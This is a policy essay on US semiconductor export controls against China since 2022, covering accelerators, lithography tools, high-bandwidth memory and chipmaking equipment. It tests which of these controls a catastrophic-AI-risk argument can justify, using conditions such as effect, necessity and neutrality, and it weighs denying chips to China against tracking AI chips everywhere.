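# Which semiconductor restrictions a catastrophic AI risk argument can justify

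## The chip supply chain, the controls and the reasons given for them

Semiconductor export controls require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain chips, or the machines and software for making them, to certain countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the hardware behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has also tried to get the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make much of that hardware, to take part. Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of calculation, or compute, and few companies can make the chips that supply it.

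Officials and commentators most often defend the controls on grounds of strategic competition, arguing that the United States should keep its lead over a rival state regardless of how dangerous the technology is. They also cite catastrophic AI risk, the chance that highly capable AI causes mass harm, either because someone misuses it for a biological or cyber attack or because humans lose control of it. Both grounds can support the same restriction, and official texts often combine them. But a government that cares about only one of them might draw up a much shorter list of restrictions.

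### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known accelerators but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints them on silicon wafers. In China, Huawei designs a rival line called Ascend, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) manufactures it.

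Engineers sort manufacturing processes by node, a label in nanometres that once described the size of a transistor's parts and now mostly marks a generation of the technology. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips. Chips made on mature nodes, which are about 28 nanometres and larger, go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

Chip factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest lines, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a longer wavelength. Immersion DUV machines pass it through water to sharpen the image, and factories use them for mature chips and some advanced ones. Dry DUV machines, which don't use water, print mature chips and the coarser layers of advanced chips.

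SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses multipatterning, which exposes one layer of a chip several times on an immersion machine to print finer features than a single exposure could. The technique has been critical to SMIC's 7-nanometre production, which includes AI chips for Huawei, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

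Besides lithography machines, chipmaking requires tools that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away, implant ions, clean the surface and measure the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell such equipment. Much of it works for both old and new nodes. CSIS quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as arguing that most of the tools for 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre production could plausibly be used on a 28-nanometre line too. An exporter therefore often cannot tell from the machine what the buyer will make with it.

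The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Otherwise, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars spends much of its time idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips, linking them with vertical connections through the silicon, and placing the stack right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

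Advanced packaging joins processor and memory in one unit, and the standard method is TSMC's "chip on wafer on substrate" process. The finished accelerators go into servers in data centres. Shortly after the December 2024 controls, CSIS wrote that a leading data centre might hold as many as 100,000 Nvidia chips and cost billions of dollars, and that the industry was already discussing centres with a million chips.

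### How a US control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the export rules. It usually requires a licence rather than banning exports outright, and it announces how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" comes close to a ban in practice.

The bureau can attach the licence requirement to a country, a use or a company. A country-wide control covers every buyer in a country. An end-use control covers an item only when it is going to a named use or facility, such as a factory that makes advanced chips. The bureau controls exports to particular companies through the Entity List, a register of organisations to which exports need a licence that it usually refuses. According to CSIS, the basic design for chipmaking equipment applies country-wide controls to machines that are useful only at advanced nodes, and end-use or company-based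 controls to the much larger set of machines that serve both old and new nodes.

Most of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, so American rules would achieve little if they covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC's factories rely on US equipment. The same reasoning brings Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory under US law. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with US equipment. CSIS notes that this could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment made by any company in the world. The bureau exempted exports from countries that apply equivalent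 controls, with Japan and the Netherlands in mind, but South Korea did not get the exemption.

### The controls since 2022

The present regime began on 7 October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau required licences for advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking equipment bound for China, and for items for Chinese supercomputers. It widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory produce advanced chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for.

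Nvidia responded by modifying its chips to fall below the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule measured a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, which is its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It also limited performance density, so that a buyer could not reach the same total by using more chips of a smaller size, and extended the licence requirement to many countries through which chips might reach China. A companion rule tightened the controls on equipment.

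The package of 2 December 2024 was the broadest. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists 140 additions to the Entity List and new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The bureau also restricted HBM country-wide for the first time. The stated aim of many of the equipment controls was to make multipatterning harder. Six weeks later, just before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set licence rules and quotas for chip exports to much of the world.

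The second Trump administration first tightened the controls, telling Nvidia, AMD and Intel in April 2025 that they needed licences to sell China chips that had not previously required them, including Nvidia's H20. It later let H20 sales resume. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra (2026), President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for that class of chip with case-by-case review.

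Congress has moved the other way. In July 2026 lawmakers set out to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026) called a new escalation in the technology rivalry (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act covers location tracking for chips, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

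These bills are likely but not certain to pass. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, as giving up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them become law. The same report attributes the new momentum to a counter-intelligence scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and does not mention fear of what AI itself might do as a cause.

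### The reasons on the record

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that people still quote to explain it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" approach, content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This is an argument from strategic competition, because the goal is a distance between two countries and no level of AI capability, however harmless, would satisfy it.

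The rule itself rests on different and more specific reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing "to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", to design and test weapons, and to watch its own citizens. The rule describes AI as an instrument of the Chinese state. It also refers repeatedly to weapons of mass destruction, because computers can model nuclear explosions and missile flight. That concern applies just as much to a supercomputer that runs no AI, so these references are not a warning about AI catastrophe, though they can look like one.

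A year later, frontier AI had become a central concern. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", meaning large general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. It said such models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and it tied this to China's aim of surpassing the American military. Thea Kendler, then a senior Commerce Department official, came closer to a safety argument. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, a trade publication's record of her remarks, she spoke of limiting China's access to "the dangerous absolute capabilities that could emerge from future AI models". In the same sentence she gave a second purpose, a "relative AI advantage over China". Her terms "absolute" and "relative" accurately describe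 the two grounds, which she presented together without choosing between them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) is the first rule to clearly raise the risk of misuse by people outside any government. The bureau justified the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by writing that AI applications that use it can "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" and support powerful cyber attacks. This is fully a catastrophic-risk argument, but it covers only one part of the package. The bureau justified the equipment controls by citing China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry and a world-class military.

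On 7 December 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, as CSIS quotes her, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Her concern was whether the controls would work, which would matter whatever the reason for having them.

The misuse argument peaked in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), which introduced the AI Diffusion Framework, warned that better models would help "malicious actors" develop chemical or biological weapons. Even then, the White House also stated a competitive aim. Its fact sheet from the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

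The present administration no longer includes the misuse argument among its stated reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule on the H200, cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the benefits of American leadership in AI. Several of its conditions protect American customers from shortages. Its closest provision to a safeguard against misuse is a requirement that Chinese buyers screen their own customers and block unauthorised remote access. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, said in a statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

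The bureau did not give loss of control, the other half of catastrophic AI risk, as a reason for any of these measures. Kendler's phrase is broad enough to include it, but she did not mention it explicitly. The governing statute may partly explain the omission. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the agency to control items that could serve threatening military programmes, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including human rights. An AI-designed pathogen clearly falls under weapons of mass destruction, but no category obviously covers an AI system that escapes its developers' control. An official who wanted to cite that risk would probably have to call it a matter of foreign policy.

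### The yard and the fence

Sullivan's policy also acquired a slogan, "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would restrict few technologies but restrict them severely. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology who favours narrower controls, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard was never small. He points out that officials had at the same time declared computing, biotechnology and clean energy all vital to national security, which brought whole supply chains under the policy. They also drew the line for advanced logic chips at 16/14 nanometres when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. Officials changed the limits each time Nvidia designed a chip to fit them. By Triolo's count, the government has put more than a thousand Chinese firms on its lists since 2022.

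CSIS considers much the same record but finds the December 2024 package broadly consistent with the controls' original aims, which were to keep advanced AI chips from China, stop China from making its own, and continue selling it less advanced products so that American firms keep their revenue. On that view, the later rules mostly closed gaps in the first one, because a ban on chips achieves little if the buyer can import the memory and machines to build them. The two accounts are compatible. If the aim is to deny a whole country a capability, every substitute becomes a candidate for control, so the range of restricted products grows even though the aim stays the same.

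Triolo also describes hearing US officials argue that the first country to build superintelligent AI will gain a decisive military advantage, so China must not get there first. This is easy to mistake for an argument about catastrophe because the stakes are as high as in any safety argument, but the officials' concern is who owns the system, whereas someone who feared the system itself would also worry about an American one.

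The restrictions now in force or before Congress fall into five groups.

| Group | What it covers | Main form of US control | Companies most involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Data-centre AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell | Country-wide licences, with limits set by performance | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, Huawei |
| Lithography and other tools | EUV and the more capable immersion DUV machines; deposition, etching and measuring equipment | Country-wide for advanced-node tools; end-use or company-based for shared ones | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
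| Memory | HBM; factories for advanced ordinary and storage memory | Country-wide for newer HBM; end-use for older HBM and for factories | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Company listings | Named chipmakers, toolmakers and their partners | Entity List, in some cases with the foreign direct product rule | Huawei, SMIC |
| Mature chips | Chips of about 28 nanometres and older, and the equipment for them | Few country-wide controls; listings and end-use rules reach some factories | SMIC and the equipment makers |

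## What a restriction must do to count as protection against catastrophe

Justifying any of these restrictions as protection against catastrophe requires four premises: some AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe, developers can reach those capabilities only with very large amounts of compute, that much compute requires hardware that a government can identify, and restricting that hardware lowers the risk. If any of these premises is false for a particular product, restricting that product may still be good policy, but the risk of catastrophe does not justify it.

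### From a dangerous capability to a chip

Studying chips cannot settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and people who believe it could define the danger more or less broadly. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, defines it very broadly in *The Closing Window*. That definition covers any system that can cause a catastrophe directly, that can substantially help to build one that does, or that somebody could modify into either. A model that is good at AI research would qualify even if it could not hurt anyone by itself.

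Capability is strongly linked to compute in general-purpose models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that renting enough compute for a run of that size would cost at least $100 million.

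The link between training compute and capability is weaker for specialised models. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reflected this difference by requiring reports on models trained on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Controls on the largest clusters would do little to stop someone from training a dangerous model with that little compute.

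The hardware is easy to identify, at least for now. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, all of which people can copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a physical object, officials can measure computing power, and very few companies make the chips. Data-centre AI chips are also rare. By the paper's estimate, they were less than 1% of all chips made at 7 nanometres or below in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

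Whether a restriction lowers the risk depends partly on when it takes effect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, as Barnett notes, but only a few can run the finished model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the leading open models, and anybody who has them can copy them. Hardware controls can therefore delay the creation of a dangerous model but can do very little about one that has already been published.

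### Misuse, loss of control and haste

The three usual accounts of how a catastrophe might happen require different controls. In *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) pair malicious use with limits on who gets the technology. They pair loss of control with safety rules that inspectors can verify in the data centres where companies train and test models, and strategic instability with guarantees about the balance of power.

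The most familiar argument for denying chips is that it helps prevent misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares export controls on high-end AI chips with those on dual-use chemical and biological inputs. The comparison is limited because a terrorist needs the chemical precursor itself, but hardly any terrorist would buy 50,000 accelerators. The terrorist would use a model that somebody else had trained. Chip controls help against misuse indirectly, by slowing developers who would publish a dangerous model's weights or sell access to it without checking their customers. That is a reason to judge chip buyers by how they handle their models, and nationality is at best a rough guide to that.

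Controls on AI models are more direct than controls on chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how US export law moved from chips to weights to whole models, and describes a government letter that required a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

Loss of control can start with any developer, so the risk supports rules for everyone who trains very large models. Barnett sketches a regime in which states would forbid training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that undermines the threshold. People could keep using existing models. Export controls do only a small part of this, but Barnett still wants them for chipmaking equipment because a few factories are easier to inspect than many. At a minimum, Barnett would let the equipment go only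 to jurisdictions likely to accept verification later. China could therefore qualify by agreeing to inspections, which no argument from strategic competition would support.

Haste makes the other two dangers worse. A developer afraid of losing a race may skip safety work, and a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. One response is to limit both sides and let each inspect the other. Another is to widen the leader's advantage with export controls so that it can be careful without falling behind. That helps only if the leader uses its advantage to be more careful, and supporters and critics of the controls disagree about whether denying technology to rivals counts as a safety measure at all.

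### Six conditions

From these premises, and from the fact that restrictions cost something, it is possible to derive what a restriction must achieve.

| Condition | What a government should be able to show | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The item adds materially to the compute available for frontier models | Mostly over where "materially" begins |
| Effect | The restriction still changes the outcome after buyers substitute, smuggle or rent | Over the evidence |
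| Separability | Officials can control the item without also hitting ordinary civilian uses | People with a strict view of the risk would drop this condition |
| Necessity | Licensing, reporting or inspection would not work as well | Over how far the buyer's government would cooperate |
| Proportionality | The cost is reasonable for the risk it removes | Over how to measure either |
| Neutrality | The government would accept the same rule for other holders, including its own companies | Many supporters of denying chips to a rival would drop this condition |

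Contribution and separability resemble limits that compute-governance writers set on their own proposals. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI chips from controls, which for now exempts consumer hardware. They would use compute controls only against harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, in which they include catastrophic risks and many national security risks. They also ask governments to protect privacy, review every threshold at least once a year and add legal safeguards such as judicial review. The yearly reviews are meant to loosen controls as well as tighten them, for example by loosening controls on an item that has become freely available on the open market.

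Sastry and colleagues chose a narrow scope knowing that these exclusions would leave some risky uses of compute unrestricted. As hardware and software improve, they write, people will be able to reach more and more risky capabilities with "ungovernable" compute, and society should use its governable compute to build defences first.

Critics of the current controls focus on whether they have much effect. Chinese companies have built models on chips just below the American limits, which is one reason *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) calls chip controls "leaky proxies" for controls on AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also cites smuggling through third countries and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose efficient open-weight models compete with far more expensive American ones. These are good reasons to expect less from the controls, but they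 do not show that the controls have no effect. Chatham House itself says that evidence suggests they limit Chinese companies' compute. A restriction that stops half of a rival's accelerators meets the condition of having an effect if the missing half would have mattered.

Long-run substitution is harder to judge. Sastry and colleagues warn that pressure on one part of the supply chain moves demand to other parts. A buyer without the best chips uses more of the weaker ones, and a country without access to foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own industry. If it succeeds, the control will have delayed the country by some years but also helped create a supply chain that nobody outside the country can monitor. A measure that meets the test of effect in 2026 can therefore have raised the risk by 2036.

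Whether a restriction is necessary depends on which alternatives are ready to use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for practical readiness. Cloud companies already record which customers use which accelerators and for how long. Classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks on large customers need some coordination between providers but no new science. Meters inside the chip that count its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and perhaps another four years to become widespread.

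In a country whose companies and officials cooperate, reporting and identity checks may achieve most of what a ban would, in which case the ban would fail the necessity test. For a government that refuses inspectors, most of the milder measures that could replace denying it chips do not exist yet. Export controls have a similar gap. Ansari observes that they depend on officials being able to follow a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

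Neutrality has a precedent in nuclear law. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the chip controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime and compares them with Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that have not met international safeguards. A buyer can qualify under such a rule by meeting the safeguards. Neutrality requires a government to apply criteria that it would also accept for itself, but it can still treat buyers differently. A supporter of denial can reply that a government which conceals accidents, or would use AI weapons recklessly, is more dangerous than another government would be with the same chips. That reply is compatible with neutrality if the restricting government states the conduct it objects to and would lift the restriction once the conduct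 changed.

World trade law applies a looser test. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) explains that World Trade Organization panels leave the member to judge necessity largely for itself, but ask whether the measure has a plausible, good-faith link to the security interest. Panels also decide for themselves whether there is an emergency. Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test in 2020 because the panel could not connect the country's fear of terrorism with its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating television. The United States failed to prove an emergency when it defended its steel tariffs.

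China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but it has not reached a panel. Jaffe expects the United States to pass the plausibility check but calls the case as a whole "a surprisingly close call". Neither check covers whether a restriction's costs are proportionate or whether milder alternatives exist, so a restriction could be lawful and still fail as a safety measure. A restriction might also succeed as a safety measure and be unlawful, because a danger that comes from the technology itself is not obviously an emergency between states.

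### How long a tenfold gap lasts

Even a control that nobody evades loses its effect over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability today using all its hardware, and a rival has a tenth as much. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor *f* each year, the rival can reach it after log 10 ÷ log *f* years.

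The answer depends on *f*, and estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10 for all training combined, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At 10, the tenfold gap delays a rival by one year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16 or 60, depending on how it averaged the trends. It looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model, which is close to a rival's situation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22, inferred from the falling price of running open models, and notes that this is close to an older estimate that the compute needed for training halved every 8.4 months.

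*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more the more compute a developer has. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. On that evidence, a rival with little compute would gain less from each new idea than the leader does, and controls would work better than the headline figures suggest. In an Epoch AI article, Ho converts the result to a 2.23-fold efficiency gain per year for runs of 10²³ operations, but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so the figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

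| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay from a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Epoch AI | 2.23× | 2.9 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22× | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2× to 50× | 3.3 years to 7 months |
| MIRI, two ways of averaging | 16× and 60× | 10 months and 7 months |

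The calculation makes the delay look too short by assuming that the rival learns every new method as soon as the leader does, and too long by assuming that the rival buys no more hardware. If the compute used in the rival's training runs also grew fivefold a year, the pace that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most demanding models, the delay would be about seven months under Ho's best guess. Automation could shorten it further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is intellectual work, which AI might take over relatively early.

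This weakens the safety argument more than the strategic one. A rival with a tenth of the leader's hardware reaches today's dangerous capability within a year or so, but the leader has advanced by then and can stay ahead for as long as the hardware gap lasts. Sastry and colleagues, like Kendler, distinguish absolute from relative capability. A government that fears what a certain model could do gets only a postponement, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may determine only the timing of a capability's spread, who gets it and for what purpose. The delay is useful if somebody uses it, for instance to fix vulnerable software or negotiate inspections, so a government that justifies a restriction by the delay should be able to say what the time will be used for.

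### When the stakes seem to outweigh the conditions

Someone who takes the risk seriously enough may find these conditions too demanding, especially separability. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion, and that restricting some widely used machine would lower its probability by one in ten thousand. The restriction would then be worth $100 billion, which would justify it even if it cost carmakers and appliance manufacturers $50 billion and most of the machines were never used for AI chips. Someone who believes no amount of money could match the loss from human extinction would consider even the $1,000 trillion figure far too low.

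The argument rests on irreversibility as well as large numbers. A government can lift a licence requirement next year and the lost trade will partly return, but it can't recall hardware that has spread around the world or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Rising efficiency also changes which hardware is dangerous. If the compute developers need falls tenfold each year, hardware that is irrelevant to frontier AI today may be enough for a dangerous model in three or four years, and by then it will be too widely owned to control. A government that waits until it can separate the dangerous items from the rest might therefore act too late to control them.

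But the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction. Any general-purpose technology has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so it would support restrictions on mature chips, power equipment and the training of engineers. Some proposals already go far in this direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban research into more efficient AI chips and discusses making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable. Its supporters may be right that the danger warrants this, but a government can't use reasoning that justifies almost any restriction to choose between them.

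The figure of one in ten thousand is also invented, and nobody can measure the real one, which might be negative. Restrictions on ordinary industrial goods give the target country its strongest reason to build a separate supply chain, and they antagonise the allies whose companies lose the sales. They also use up goodwill that a later agreement on inspections would need. Barnett lists a wider spread of chipmaking and states' refusal to accept verification among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. When a restriction is broad and its benefit speculative, these side effects can easily outweigh the benefit. Barnett's recommendations for the present are accordingly modest and aim to keep today's burden relatively small. They include tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres.

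Under the strict view, a government that fears catastrophe can reasonably accept more harm to civilian buyers than it would for an ordinary security risk, if the restricted machine contributes heavily to frontier compute and there is good evidence that restricting it works. But a restriction that does not lower the probability of a catastrophe has no value as protection, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

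## Denying chips to one country or tracking them everywhere

People who agree that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe are divided over the condition of neutrality. Some want the United States to withhold chips from China, the only rival close to the frontier. Others want governments to track the location and use of every large cluster of AI chips, including American ones. Both groups describe their policy as a safety measure, but they disagree about whose AI is dangerous.

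### What a lead is for

Supporters of denial argue that each additional frontier developer adds another chance of an accident, a theft or a reckless decision, and another party that would have to sign any agreement. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by an American who works on the controls, compares this to the spread of nuclear weapons. It ranks non-proliferation combined with cooperation on reactor safety and waste as the best policy, non-proliferation alone as second best, and cooperation with no restrictions as the worst. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons mostly do harm when a government decides to use them, whereas an AI developer might lose control of a system without anybody deciding to do harm. Cutting the number of developers from three to two also helps less if the remaining two are rushing.

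Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, first defended the controls more on grounds of competition than of caution. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that they would determine whether one country or two had very powerful AI, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) again stressed competition, warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to repress their citizens and alter the balance of power.

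Amodei's most recent proposal suggests how much of the buffer he would give up for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws that would let the US government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. In late 2025, the MIRI team estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Two or three of Amodei's proposed waits would use up that lead, unless the hardware gap kept restoring it. His argument can therefore support short delays at critical points, but not the halt of possibly decades that the MIRI team wants.

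Denying chips to China might also help bring about an agreement. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits on both sides than one that expects to win, and a government that gives up its advantage before talks begin has less to bargain with. Supporters add that the diplomatic damage from the controls is already done, and that China would not start trusting the United States again just because it relented.

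But the better the controls work, the more the United States would have to give up in an equal deal. China's leaders are unlikely to accept permanent second place, so an agreement would probably set the same limits for both countries. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of one proposed agreement concedes that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, although the United States would have more. The controls also work as leverage only if the United States is openly willing to trade them. When the Biden and Trump administrations imposed or revised them, neither presented them as something it would trade for limits on both countries' AI.

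### How denial could add to the danger

Critics of denial think it speeds up the race. A Chinese developer who expects to lose access to foreign chips has strong reasons to stockpile them, find methods that need less compute and support a domestic chip industry. American politicians who have defended the controls as a way to stay ahead will find it harder to argue for slowing down. Denying chips to China also would not stop American companies from cutting corners. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid development is already driving developers to do so, and that the result could be catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

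Zilan Qian's "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" argues that Americans damage cooperation and hinder the cause of AI safety, in China and elsewhere, when they call export controls safety. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* recounts in its reply to her that American researchers have told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls and assumed they would support it. The researchers reason that everyone should want the controls because everyone wants to avoid extinction and having fewer frontier developers makes it less likely. Their Chinese colleagues notice that the controls also determine who gets to keep the technology. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Americans increasingly see the competition as a matter of national security rather than innovation. People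 who see it that way will have trouble convincing a Chinese audience that the controls are for everyone's benefit.

The reply agrees that export controls create winners and losers, that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with them, and that containment makes engagement somewhat harder. But it argues that different institutions can handle controls and engagement. The US government and the think tank RAND can work on controls while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers. Some of those talks, such as those on safety frameworks, have succeeded while the controls were in force. The reply also calls it ridiculous to think that Chinese companies would take no safety measures without Western help. That is a fair point, but it weakens the case for denial, because denying chips to Chinese developers improves safety less if they are already careful.

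The essay's largest concession is that its author sees no clear safety need to limit Chinese frontier models, since current models seem well below the dangerous level. It suggests that the United States could stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad cloud access, with some monitoring for dangerous workloads. American companies would keep the hardware and could cut off a customer. This would meet the condition of necessity better than a ban on both chips and cloud access. However, the judgement about current models has not held up well. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 because it feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism.

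The reply also defends the safety label by stretching it to cover mass surveillance and other human rights abuses. These may be good reasons to restrict exports to a particular government, but a government could commit them with AI that poses no risk of catastrophe.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether lifting the controls would make an agreement more likely. Suppose that, compared with an even race, an agreement is worth *A*, and the lead from the controls is worth *L* if there is no agreement. Let *p* be the chance of an agreement with the controls in place, and *d* how much lifting them would raise that chance. Lifting the controls is better if *d* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If *p* is 10% and the lead is worth a tenth as much as an agreement, lifting the controls would have to raise the chance of an agreement by more than nine percentage points, nearly doubling it.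 If the lead is worth only a fiftieth as much, lifting them would have to raise the chance by more than 1.8 points.

Nobody knows these numbers, but we can use them to see where the two sides disagree. Supporters of the controls tend to think an agreement is unlikely whatever happens to chips, so they care most about the outcome without one. They also think *d* might be negative, because lifting the controls would give away leverage. Critics think the United States already has plenty of leverage and that a lack of trust is the obstacle. Some would also say that *L* is negative, because a leader in a hurry makes everyone less safe. A government can influence *L* by making binding commitments about how it will use its lead.

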